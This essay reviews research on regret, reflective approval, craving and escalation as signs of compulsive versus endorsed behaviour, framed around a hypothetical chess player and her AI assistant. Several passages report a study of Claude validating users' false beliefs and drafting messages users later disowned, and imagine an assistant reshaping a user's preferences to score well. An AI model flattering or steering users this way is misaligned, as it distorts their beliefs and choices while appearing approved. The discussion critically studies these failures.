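*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong et al., 2004) reports a 2002 telephone survey of over 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that if they had to do it over again, they would not have started smoking. Regret was more common among smokers who had tried to quit more often and among those who felt more addicted, as one would expect if regret tracks compulsion. But it was also more common among those who worried about their health, found smoking expensive, or thought that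 society disapproved of it, all of which are possible without any loss of control.

Fong and colleagues argue that such widespread regret casts doubt on the idea that smoking is the best choice for smokers by their own standards, which is roughly what Becker and Murphy's theory implies. Regret is less useful for telling smokers apart. Suppose that half of all smokers smoke compulsively and that all of these regret starting. Of every 100 smokers, 90 have regrets, so 40 of the 50 who are not compulsive must have them too. The likelihood ratio is then 100/80, or 1.25. If 90% of smokers are compulsive, regret could identify them almost perfectly. The survey doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. It also asked about starting to smoke, and someone may wish they had never started but still endorse smoking today because quitting would now be unpleasant.

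In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues followed 29 young Android users, nearly all students, for a week. When participants closed Instagram, Facebook, YouTube or the Korean messenger KakaoTalk, they sometimes received a prompt to say which parts of the session they regretted. They regretted at least part of 26.5% of the 4,069 sessions for which they answered the prompt. The share ranged from 18.1% for KakaoTalk to 41.9% for Instagram.

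The differences within each app are more informative. Participants seldom regretted searching, posting or messaging, but often regretted scrolling through feeds and recommended videos. They described checking a feed again after five minutes and finding nothing new, or opening an app to send a message and drifting into something else. People don't seem to endorse this kind of use, so regret is some evidence of it.

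A more recent study by Guo and colleagues looked at intentions directly. It captured a screenshot from 17 people's phones every five seconds for a week, and at the end of each day participants marked the sessions they regretted. They regretted unintentional use most. When they opened a social media app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. They regretted those sessions only slightly more than the ones where they kept to their purpose.

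Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, found a stronger effect for time. Across 1,445 sessions by 21 people, the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers included both in one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People therefore did not especially regret long sessions they had planned. But participants judged the gap themselves, and someone who already regrets a session may be more likely to say they had meant to stop sooner.

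These results suggest that regret is a better sign of unwanted use than hours spent. But unwanted use includes ordinary temptation, which is common. Cho and colleagues recruited people who used the apps daily, not people who had trouble with them, and still found some regret in about a quarter of sessions. We would therefore expect a single regretful message like Mara's from almost anybody.

Regret also depends on what else the person could have been doing. Cho's participants said their regret about a session depended on whether they should have been studying, sleeping or talking to the people they were eating with. Ahmed and colleagues found more regret at night and after people had used productivity apps. Mara might play four games on both Friday and Sunday, find it equally hard to stop, and regret only Sunday's games because she has to get up on Monday.

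### Looking back from further away

Cho's participants had five minutes to respond before the prompt disappeared. Keinan and Kivetz show in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people's answers can be quite different years later. They asked 63 airport travelers and park visitors to recall having to choose between work and pleasure, some in the previous week and others at least five years earlier. Each person rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

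| | Choice made last week | Choice made five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret about choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Guilt about choosing pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Regret about choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeling of having missed out by choosing work | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Keinan and Kivetz explain that guilt about indulging fades, while the sense of having missed out persists or grows. In another experiment, students thinking about a winter break that had ended a week earlier mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's break mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, traveled or spent more. Alumni looking back forty years felt this second kind of regret even more strongly.

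These people regretted exercising *too much* control, which seriously weakens the inference from regret to impaired control. If Mara went to bed at ten every night of her thirties, she might regret it at seventy.

In these experiments, different people judged the recent and the distant choices, so the results don't show any one person's regret changing over time. Someone asked for a choice from five years ago will also probably think of a memorable one, such as missing a friend's wedding to finish a report, because they have forgotten the ordinary evenings. A further experiment avoids this memory problem by giving everyone the same choice between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When they imagined having chosen yesterday, 33% thought the salad would be the more regrettable choice, compared with 70% when they imagined having chosen five years ago. But this choice was hypothetical, and few people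 are likely to regret a dessert choice for five years.

Keinan and Kivetz accept that compulsive buyers and longtime smokers are likely to regret indulging when it leads to severe debt or illness. In Fong and colleagues' survey, older smokers were more likely to have regrets than younger ones, which fits this. If regret about ordinary indulgence usually fades, regret that lasts or grows is better evidence that something was wrong. Lasting regret isn't proof of compulsion, though, because older smokers have also had more time to get ill.

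There is no single right moment to measure regret. Right after the last game, Mara may be annoyed at losing, and she doesn't yet know how she will feel at work. Twenty years later, she may remember the tournament she won but none of the mornings after late nights. A reasonable compromise is to look at what she says the next day and again some weeks later, and to give most weight to regrets that appear both times. The later judgment should preferably be about the whole run of late nights, because fifty of them might lose her a promotion even if each one does little harm.

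The regret people predict also depends on the time frame in the question. When Keinan and Kivetz asked people to predict their regret about the desserts, 27% expected to regret the salad more a day later, and 78% expected to regret it more five years later. When the question gave no time, 24% expected to regret the salad more, so people seem to think of the near future by default. If an assistant asked Mara "Will you regret this?", she would probably answer about the next morning.

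Asking people about regret can also change what they do. Keinan and Kivetz let students choose between two lottery prizes, a drugstore voucher and a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Without a question about regret, 40% chose the magazine. Among students who first predicted which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% did. *Remedying Hyperopia* reports field experiments in which thinking about distant regret led shoppers to buy more pleasurable things and spend more. If an assistant asked Mara at midnight how she would feel about the evening in ten years, the question might encourage her to play.

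### Regret that users volunteer

Most of these studies had to ask people about regret. An assistant usually has only what users choose to mention, and one large study suggests that this may be very little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as an interaction leaving someone with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

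A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mostly rated each conversation's *potential* for disempowerment. For example, a user who has Claude write every message to a romantic partner might end up sending things they don't mean. To find actual disempowerment, the researchers looked for markers such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". In 0.018% of conversations, they found evidence that the user had acted against their own values, which they call actualized action distortion. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted or coached, and immediately felt that it didn't sound like them.

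Sharma and colleagues warn that disempowerment can occur without such markers. A user may regret something and never return to say so, or return in a new conversation, which the study would not connect with the old one. Some people don't realize that anything went wrong. The researchers therefore think 0.018% is probably an underestimate. The figure also doesn't directly measure compulsion, since most of these regrets seem to concern a particular message rather than an activity the person couldn't stop. But the possibility of unreported regret suggests that an assistant should not take Mara's silence about her late nights as approval.

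Approval in the moment isn't much better. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. This second result is partly a product of the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to rate it highly. The first result doesn't have this problem. It suggests that a thumbs-up from Mara for an analysis at one in the morning would be weak evidence of whether she was glad to be awake.

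*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, compared how much people liked talking to the companion chatbot Replika with how they fared over a longer period. It analyzed 36,027 conversational turns from 52 users during a 21-day trial. How much users liked the interactions did not correlate with their wellbeing. Users who talked about the chatbot as a closer companion tended to like it more, but so did those who expressed more distress or criticized themselves. A largely different set of signs of distress was associated with loneliness and with declines in self-esteem and social health.

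With only 52 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest relationship, since a correlation has to be about 0.27 or more to be statistically significant if each person counts once. Wellbeing also differs from regret, because someone can be worse off and still think they chose correctly. The thesis mainly gives a reason not to use satisfaction as a substitute for either.

### Judging by the later self

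Some researchers want to build later judgments into the standard that an AI system has to meet. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a system by the whole course of events it helps to bring about, from the person's point of view at the end. Their condition is:

D(τ; θ) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events, including what the system did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed, and θ is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and it is high if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. The limit ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate.

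This has an advantage over counting thumbs-up ratings. If Mara's assistant analyzed her games every night for six months, and she then wished it had mentioned the time, the condition would count that against the assistant even if she had liked every reply. But somebody has to choose the end point from which she looks back. Kanwal and Tran use a fixed date for simplicity and mention that one could use a period of time instead. Keinan and Kivetz's results suggest that this choice could reverse the verdict, because Mara might regret the late nights after a week but be glad of them after twenty years.

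The more fundamental objection is that the assistant may have shaped the person judging it. An assistant could spend six months telling Mara that great players never sleep much. If she came to believe it, she would look back without dissatisfaction, and the assistant would get a perfect score. Some evidence suggests that people can be influenced this way. Sharma and colleagues found users who had apparently adopted false beliefs that Claude validated, and had sometimes ended relationships because of them. Most showed no regret, and these conversations got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

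Kanwal and Tran recognize this danger and add a condition that limits how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. In a simplified example, Mara's desire for late-night chess is scored from 0 to 10, and the assistant may change it by at most 2 points. If she would have been at 6 without the assistant, the condition rightly forbids it from taking her to 9 with talk about great players. But if the chess site's notifications would have taken her to 9, the condition wrongly forbids the assistant from helping her stay at 5, which is an even larger violation because it changes her score by 4 points rather than 3.

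Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient for addiction, since a person's preferences may already be developing in a harmful direction. But to choose a better baseline, a designer would need to know which of Mara's desires are compulsive. The designer can't use her later regret to identify them if the assistant has influenced it, so the most useful regrets are probably those Mara expressed before the assistant said anything about her evenings.

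### Regret that is foreseen and repeated

In *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020) define a self-control failure as a choice that violates a more important long-term goal and that the person expects to regret. They argue that researchers have been wrong to treat choosing pleasure as a failure in itself. By their definition, Mara's late game would not be a failure of self-control just because it was fun.

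Regret that someone foresees is more informative than regret that takes them by surprise. If Mara writes at midnight that she will be sorry tomorrow, keeps playing, and is sorry, her regret isn't due to bad luck or to something she learned afterwards. By contrast, one of Cho's participants always began by thinking he would watch just one short video before bed. He might only be bad at predicting his own behavior.

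Repeated regretted use matters because people normally learn from regret. Cho and colleagues point out that, in theory, people consider expected regret when they choose, so their participants should have stopped using apps in ways they regretted. They attribute the continued use to steep discounting, which counts as impaired control under some theories of compulsion but not others. Under either kind of theory, misinformation alone doesn't explain why someone keeps making a choice they expect to regret.

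Feeling bad after use can also have an innocent explanation. People say "I'll pay for this tomorrow" when they have decided that a party is worth a headache. The next day they feel terrible, as they expected, but wouldn't change anything. To rule this out, an assistant needs to see both the person's prediction and their later judgment, more than once. If 40 in 100 compulsive players and 8 in 100 others produced a sequence that ruled it out over a few months (made-up figures), the likelihood ratio would be 5.

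At 12:40 on a Tuesday morning in November, Mara pastes in a game and says she is about to play another and will be angry with herself at seven. At lunchtime she asks about an opening and mentions that she should have gone to bed after the first game. The same thing happens twice more that month, and the assistant has not asked about it any of the three times. She won every game on the last night, so her regret that time was not about losing.

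## Desire that persists on reflection

Mara's lunchtime messages in November were about the night before. They didn't mention whether she was already looking forward to the next one. Suppose that at three in the afternoon, rested and nowhere near a board, she tells the assistant that she wants to play tonight. Someone might reason:

1. Mara wants to play even when she is calm and has time to think.
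2. A passing temptation would have faded by then.
3. If a desire survives calm thought, the person stands behind it.

A craving can survive calm thought, so the third step is wrong and the argument doesn't show that Mara's chess is an endorsed preference. A former smoker may want a cigarette at every wedding for ten years and be glad each time that she didn't have one. Another observer could therefore take Mara's remark as a sign of compulsion.

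The remark is ambiguous because either wanting or approval can persist, and they don't always go together. The former smoker keeps wanting cigarettes and keeps disapproving of smoking. A runner who wakes up to heavy rain may have no desire to run but still approve of running. To learn whether Mara endorses her late games, an assistant has to find out whether her approval lasts. Some made-up figures show how much this matters:

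| Attitude in a calm moment | Of 100 compulsive players | Of 100 other players | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to play | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Wants to play and approves | 20 | 65 | 0.31 |
| Wants to play and disapproves | 60 | 15 | 4 |

A player's desire alone isn't evidence of compulsion or endorsed preference, but it becomes evidence for one or the other once the assistant knows whether the player approves of it. The 20 compulsive players who approve may have talked themselves into approving just for the afternoon. The 15 non-compulsive players who disapprove are like the former smoker, who dislikes her desire but controls it.

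### Hot and cold states

Calm moments matter because people want different things in different states. In *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) attributes much self-defeating behavior to "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, sexual desire, strong emotion and drug craving. These feel good or bad in themselves and change how attractive other things seem. Unlike tastes, they come and go quickly with circumstances. A person under their influence is in a "hot" state, and otherwise in a "cold" one.

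As a visceral factor gets stronger, it crowds out other goals. Loewenstein thinks this effect is quite specific. A hungry person will probably be shortsighted about food but no more impatient than usual about money.

People in a cold state also tend to underestimate how a hot state will affect them, which researchers call the hot-cold empathy gap. *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* reports an experiment with 98 smokers, some of whom predicted how much they would value smoking at a later session, when they would be craving a cigarette. Those who weren't craving one when they made the prediction underestimated this value, but those who were craving one did not.

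*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people who were taking buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. They chose between cash and an extra dose in five days, when their regular dose would be overdue. They valued the extra dose at a median of $35 if asked just after a regular dose, and $60 if asked just before one, when they were craving it. They would receive the extra dose at the same future point in both cases, so only their present state differed. When they were craving and could have the extra dose immediately, they valued it at $75. They therefore seem to have predicted its future value to them less accurately when they were satisfied, although the sample was tiny.

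The gap also affects memory. According to *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, people who are not tired underestimate how much tiredness drove what they or someone else did earlier, and credit other causes instead. In Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein says that however often our states fluctuate, "it just seems we don't learn about this".

Mara may sincerely say at lunch that she'll want only one game tonight and still be wrong, so an assistant should treat her remark as poor evidence of what she will want at midnight. If she also says that one game is the right number, her remark could be much better evidence of what she approves of. Her forecasts at midnight are suspect too. Loewenstein points out that people buy more groceries when they shop hungry. Similarly, a plan she makes at midnight to play all Saturday may mostly reflect how she feels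 when she makes it.

### Cues

Steep discounting makes a reward more tempting simply because it is near in time. Loewenstein argues that nearness matters only when it sets off a visceral response, and that other cues can do the same. He cites a study of pregnant women, most of whom said they wanted to avoid anesthesia during childbirth. Most changed their minds once labor began. If discounting explained this, some should have changed their minds as labor approached, but none did.

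He also reinterprets Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have a small treat immediately or a better one if they waited. Children found waiting harder when they could see either treat, even the better one. A photograph of the better treat helped them wait, presumably because it reminded them of the reward without making them hungrier.

Almost anything that a person associates with a reward can act as a cue, including a time of day, a room or a sound. Loewenstein suggests that the strongest cue may be a small taste of the reward itself. For Mara, that would be the first game. If cues trigger her desire, it should be strongest:

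- around the hour when she usually plays
- in her usual chair, or after a notification from the chess site
- after she has played one game
- in whatever mood usually leads her to play

*The effect of negative emotions on smoking craving* links smokers' bad moods to their cravings, although both measures rely on the smokers' own reports. If Mara plays to escape a bad mood, her desire to play should rise after a bad day at work as well as at eleven o'clock.

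A desire that follows this pattern isn't necessarily compulsive, since habits and many desires people endorse also depend on cues. Wanting wine only with dinner, for example, isn't a sign of compulsion. The pattern is mainly useful for deciding when an assistant should look for Mara's considered opinion, which is when few of these cues are present.

### Desires in ordinary life

People very often disapprove of desires they still feel. In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a device that signaled them seven times a day for a week. Most participants were students, and the average age of the whole group was 25. At each signal, participants reported whether they had felt a desire in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with a personal goal, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they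 had acted on it.

Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, sleep or drink. About 47% conflicted at least mildly with a goal, and participants tried to resist 42%. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did. The strength of a desire was unrelated to whether it conflicted with a goal. This is a good reason to distinguish wanting from approval, though conflict is not quite the same as disapproval. Someone on a diet can notice that eating cake conflicts with it and still approve of having some on a birthday.

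Participants rated 6.3% of their desires "irresistible", the top of the strength scale. Yet Hofmann and colleagues estimate that when participants tried to resist a desire this strong, they acted on it only about 26% of the time. If Mara says she can't resist another game, an assistant shouldn't take that literally.

Acting on a desire despite trying to resist it was also fairly common. The figures imply that this happened with about 7% of all desires, or nearly three times per participant during the week, and the signals would have missed many other occasions. Heavy drinking made resistance much less effective. Very drunk participants acted on 55% of the desires they resisted, compared with 66% of those they didn't resist.

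A larger study, *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, collected 41,461 reports and found a self-control conflict in 33.9%. Only 7.1% of the reports were about resisting a temptation, while most of the conflicts were about starting or continuing a task such as studying. Both percentages are shares of all reports, so they aren't comparable with Hofmann's 47%, which is a share of desires. Like most of the conflicts in this study, Mara's struggle at eleven might be less about resisting temptation, in her case chess, than about getting up and going to bed.

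### Craving as a marker of addiction

In *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*, Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and propose craving as a marker for addictions to behaviors as well as substances. They accept that people also crave food when fasting and company when isolated, but the craving they propose as a marker persists without deprivation, takes priority over other rewards, and is involuntary and unwanted.

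In statistical analyses of the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders, craving distinguishes especially well between people with more and less severe problems, and people tend to meet this criterion before the others. Craving may therefore be an early sign that controlled use is becoming addictive.

Some of the most relevant evidence on behaviors such as gambling and pornography use comes from diary studies, in which people answer short questionnaires on their phones during the day. Gamblers were more likely to gamble in the few hours after their craving rose, and researchers found the same for pornography use. Similar studies of many drugs have found that craving predicts use.

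Allache and colleagues say that more data are needed to show that craving is central to loss of control over behaviors. Even with drugs, craving doesn't always predict continued use, and how well it predicts relapse depends on when and how researchers measure it. They also warn that with natural behaviors, craving may overlap with healthy motivation, so questionnaires need a precise definition of it.

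This overlap is a serious problem for an assistant. Contented players probably also feel a stronger desire for chess before they play. An enthusiast could also want a seventh game right after six, without having been deprived of chess, and prefer chess to most other things. The clearest difference is that a person with a craving doesn't want to have it. An assistant would have to know whether Mara approves of her desire before it could call the desire a craving.

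### Why trust reflection?

One objection to relying on approval is that people can talk themselves into it. Imagine a smoker who fails to quit three times and then starts to say that smoking keeps him slim and that life is short. He approves of smoking whenever he thinks about it, but his approval may be a way of coping with his failure to quit. Loewenstein notes that people readily invent reasons for their preferences. Someone who likes a shape only because they have seen it often may say they like its symmetry. The study of smokers' moods also discusses "self-exempting beliefs", which smokers use to persuade themselves that the usual warnings don't apply to them.

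How much this matters depends on what makes an action a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes "coherentist" theories, on which a person governs himself if his motive fits his own point of view, whatever the origin or quality of that view. On these theories, the smoker governs himself. Other theories also require that he be able to revise his view when his reasoning goes against it. If he learns that smoking doesn't keep him slim and immediately finds another reason to approve of it, slimness was probably not why he approved.

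This test can be unfair to people who love something but are bad at explaining why. Mara might give three poor reasons for loving chess and still love it. Her defense of the late nights is more suspicious if she began making it only after failing to end them. Even then, if her new view is sincere and lasts, it meets the definition of an endorsed preference, however she came to hold it.

Another objection is that if Mara's desire to play is not fully hers until she approves of it, her approval seems to need approval from a third-order desire, and so on forever. Frankfurt first relied on decisive identification to end the series, but according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to "satisfaction", the absence of any restlessness or resistance toward the motive. That avoids adding another level, but a person might also stop resisting because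 they have given up.

The philosopher Gary Watson replaces higher-order desires with values. On his account, what counts is which actions Mara judges worth doing, and this judgment needn't be a desire about her desires. Michael Bratman appeals instead to plans and standing policies, such as a policy of giving the wish for another game no weight after eleven. Such a policy represents where Mara stands because it connects what she decides now with what she does later, which helps keep her life coherent over time. Its authority comes from this role, so it doesn't need approval from a higher level.

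Bratman's answer suits an assistant that remembers past conversations, since a policy should show up in many of them. Mara's October rule against starting games after eleven looks like one. But she broke it every week, so it didn't organize her evenings very well and may not have had the authority Bratman describes. The absence of a policy also doesn't show that a desire isn't hers. De Mello Ribeiro, in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues that people can act autonomously without such policies, and many people have surely never made one about their hobbies.

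Finally, the calm self may not be the true self. Few people would tell a woman in labor that she doesn't really want anesthesia because she declined it a month earlier. She now knows something about the pain that she couldn't fully imagine then. *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity* (2023) argues that people predict how a situation will feel by projecting their present state onto it, and that this doesn't usually give them knowledge. At lunch, Mara may likewise have a poor sense of how good a midnight game feels.

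The best reply is to look for approval that Mara gives in both states. Her calm judgment has some advantages, because she can then consider her job and her sleep as well as chess. But if she approves of the late games at midnight and disapproves of them at lunch, an assistant needs some reason to side with one judgment. A rule she made with both states in mind would be a fairly good reason, particularly if she made it after many late nights and still remembered what she liked about them.

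### What an assistant could compare

An assistant that records conversations can compare what Mara writes in different states. For each message, it should note separately whether she wants to play and whether she thinks the late games are a good idea.

| Messages to compare | Suggests endorsement | Suggests compulsion | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At different hours | She defends the late games in the afternoon as well as at midnight | She defends them only around midnight | She may rarely mention chess in the afternoon |
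| Before and after playing | She thinks the games are worth the lost sleep both times | She wants to stop both times, but the urge to play remains | Losing a game can sour her opinion for an hour |
| Before and after a break | She returns gladly and would choose the same hours again | She still wants the late games but had hoped the desire would fade | Enthusiasts miss chess too |

A break is useful because it removes many of the usual cues for several days. If Mara hardly thinks about chess while she is away, her playing may be mostly habit. If she misses it, the assistant learns little unless she also says how she feels about missing it. The assistant should also compare several messages of each kind, since a single afternoon or night can be unrepresentative.

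Mara spends a week at a cottage without internet. At two in the afternoon the day after she gets back, she asks the assistant about an endgame from a book. She adds that she slept well all week but wanted to be playing every night around eleven, and had hoped this would wear off. She would happily keep her early games and never start another after eleven. At 12:40 that night she pastes in a new game and writes that chess is worth more than sleep. By lunchtime the next day she wants the eleven o'clock rule again. Loving chess would explain why she missed it at the cottage, but not why she hoped to stop wanting the late games.

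## Escalation

Since her week at the cottage, Mara has gone from three hours of chess a night to four. Her desire to play seems to be growing as well as lasting, and many people would see that as a clear sign of trouble. They might reason as follows:

1. Mara plays more than she used to.
2. She plays more because the old amount no longer satisfies her.
3. Someone who needs more and more of an activity is losing control over it.

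An observer can check the first premise in her chess log, but not the second. The third premise is false for many things people get used to. For example, a coffee drinker may come to need two cups to get the effect one used to have, but then stay at two cups a day for forty years.

It also matters what has increased, because four different changes can all look like escalation:

| What increases | Example | Ordinary explanation | What would make it more telling |
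|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mara plays four hours instead of three | A tournament is coming | The extra hour breaks a limit she set |
| Intensity | She switches from ten-minute games to one-minute games | She wants to practice playing fast | Slower games no longer excite her |
| Risk taken to recover losses | She bets on her games and raises the stake after each defeat | Her next opponent is weaker | She does this again after seeing it fail |
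| Displacement | She plays instead of having dinner with her sister | They have drifted apart | She still wants to go to the dinners |

### Tolerance

The second premise describes tolerance, which means needing more of an activity or substance to get the same effect. In chess the effect is something like excitement or satisfaction, so a log of hours can't show whether the effect has weakened.

Questionnaires don't measure it well either. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues studied two popular ones in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (2025). One asks how often people have felt an urge to use social media more and more, and the other asks whether they have regularly felt dissatisfied because they wanted to spend more time on it. Neither asks whether the same amount now has less effect on them. Someone who has just discovered a hobby they love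 could answer yes to both questions about it.

Suppose three people each increase their chess study from 5 to 8, 12 and then 18 hours a week over a month. One has just taken up the game, one is a student with an exam on the history of chess, and one is playing compulsively. Their hours alone don't distinguish them. The student will probably stop the day after the exam, but the other two may both level off, if only because they run out of free time. If the compulsive player has developed tolerance, each hour is less rewarding than it used to be. For the new enthusiast, each hour may be more rewarding because skill makes the game more enjoyable, as in Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction.

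### Engagement and addiction

In the late 1990s the psychologist John Charlton suspected that researchers were confusing enthusiasm for computers with addiction, because they had borrowed their criteria from pathological gambling. The University of Bolton paper *Refining criteria for computer-related addictions* describes how he divided these criteria into two groups. The core criteria, which indicate addiction, are conflict, withdrawal, relapse and behavioral salience (the activity crowds out others). The peripheral criteria, which may show only high engagement, are tolerance, euphoria and cognitive salience (thinking about the activity a lot).

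Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, tested this division on 442 players of the online role-playing game Asheron's Call. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, and found two groups that matched Charlton's.

Charlton and Danforth also inferred, from how often players met each criterion, that people meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones. If so, growing involvement could be an early stage of addiction, although many people may never get past it. They surveyed players only once, so they didn't observe anyone moving from one stage to the next.

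Players who met the core criteria spent significantly more time playing each week than those who met only the peripheral ones, so hours are some evidence. But *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* (Ballou and Van Rooij, 2021) found that weekly hours had little or no bearing on well-being among 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers, who averaged 23 hours a week.

A person can also be addicted without being highly engaged, as *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* points out. If Mara played a single game at one in the morning every night for a year, her log would show no escalation, even if she regretted it each time and couldn't stop.

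### What clinicians make of it

For *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues asked 29 experts to judge the proposed criteria for gaming disorder. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate items anonymously, see how their ratings compare with the group's, and can revise them in later rounds. The table gives the share of experts who rated each criterion "very" or "extremely" important for three purposes.

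| Criterion | Recognizing the disorder | Telling normal from pathological gaming | Predicting whether it will last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 6.9% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Deceiving others about gaming | 10.3% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Preoccupation | 75.9% | 31% | 31% |
| Losing interest in other hobbies | 82.8% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
| Failed attempts to control gaming | 93.1% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| Jeopardizing or losing a relationship, job or education | 93.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
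| Continuing or escalating despite negative consequences | 93.1% | 96.6% | 86.2% |

The last criterion, from ICD-11, mentions escalation and still scores very well. But someone who continues at the same level despite the consequences also meets it, so the experts were probably responding to the harm rather than the escalation. Deception may score badly because people hide things for many reasons. For example, a teenager with strict parents might lie about half an hour of gaming.

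These are opinions, and the Delphi method encourages experts to converge. Some of the panel had also worked on the official manuals. However, the experts had already rejected tolerance as a way of telling normal from pathological gaming in the first round, so convergence had little effect on that result.

In a more recent clinical study, *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion and consider tolerance a strong indicator of problematic use. They compared 81 Chinese adolescents diagnosed with problematic social media use with 81 regular users. Tolerance was present in 73 of the first group and 27 of the second, a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

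The ratio is probably too high for ordinary users, because the study included only patients who spent at least 40 hours a week on social media, while the regular users averaged about 19. People selected for very heavy use are more likely to say their use has grown. The study also reports a specificity of 80% for tolerance, meaning that 80% of the adolescents without the disorder did not meet the criterion. But half of those adolescents were in a control group that did not use social media regularly. Among the regular users alone, specificity was 67%, so the criterion would have wrongly flagged one in three.

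### When more goes with better

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found that preoccupation and tolerance can accompany better well-being. They gave two social media questionnaires to 2,761 adolescents, average age 14.8, at schools in Valencia and Madrid. On both questionnaires, a model with separate core and peripheral factors fit the answers better than one with a single "addiction" factor.

They then used both factors together to predict depression, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction and self-esteem, so the estimate for the peripheral factor compares adolescents with the same core score. Higher core scores went with worse results on all five measures, and higher peripheral scores went with better results.

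An invented example shows how much this step can matter. Suppose 100 adolescents have these average depression scores, where higher is worse:

| | Low peripheral score | High peripheral score |
|---|---|---|
| Low core score | 6 (40 people) | 4 (10 people) |
| High core score | 14 (10 people) | 12 (40 people) |

In each row, the adolescents with high peripheral scores are 2 points less depressed. But if a researcher ignores the core scores, the high peripheral group averages 10.4 for depression and the low group 7.6. Preoccupation and tolerance then look harmful, but only because most people who have them also have core problems.

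This example also shows why escalation can still be informative to an assistant despite the finding. Of the 50 adolescents with high core scores, 40 have high peripheral scores, compared with 10 of the 50 with low core scores. If an assistant could see only the peripheral signs, a high peripheral score would have a likelihood ratio of 4 for core problems. Once the assistant knows about the core problems directly, the peripheral signs are no longer a bad sign. The real ratio could be much lower than in this invented case.

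The reversal itself also calls for caution. Each questionnaire has only two peripheral questions, and when two factors overlap heavily, small details of wording can affect what remains of one after accounting for the other. Ballou and Van Rooij found a less dramatic result among gamers, with peripheral criteria neither strengthening nor obscuring the link with well-being when added to the core ones. Researchers also disagree about which criteria are peripheral. Ballou and Van Rooij classed playing to escape from problems as peripheral, although it was the best single predictor of low well-being, whereas Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues got a better fit by treating it as core.

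The Spanish survey was cross-sectional. It questioned everyone at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's use had increased. It also can't show whether keen use of social media makes adolescents happier, or whether happier adolescents are keener users because they have more friends to message. Well-being is also different from endorsement, since a miserable teenager might still endorse all the time they spend online.

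### Increases that go away

Escalation does not always continue, though people often expect it to. Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues (2015), in *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, followed 4,121 adults in Ontario for five years. Each year they asked whether over-involvement in certain activities had caused them significant problems in the past twelve months. Of the 201 people who ever reported this about video games, 153 (76%) did so in only one of the five surveys, and nobody did so in all five. The share who reported a problem only once was 83% for exercise, 64% for shopping and 58% for eating, which the surveys covered for four years.

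Some people first reported a problem in the final survey and had no chance to repeat it. There seem to have been 23 of them for video games, and leaving them out lowers the 76% only to about 73%. A more serious difficulty is that reports of every behavior were most common the first time the survey asked about it. Saying yes led to a long set of extra questions, so participants may have learned to say no. The survey may also have made some of them reconsider their behavior. The average participant was 46, and the results may not apply to teenagers or to people in treatment.

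Clinical diagnoses can be unstable too. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* describes a study in which 60.4% of participants diagnosed with gaming disorder had a different diagnosis a year later, possibly because many of the cases were mild.

A problem that lasts four months may still be a compulsion while it lasts. But an assistant shouldn't assume that escalating behavior will keep escalating, or that what it learned about Mara last winter is still true.

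### Chasing losses

Some kinds of escalation are more informative because of what drives them. Chasing losses means continuing to gamble to win back lost money. DSM-5 lists it as a criterion for gambling disorder, separate from needing to bet larger amounts to feel the same excitement.

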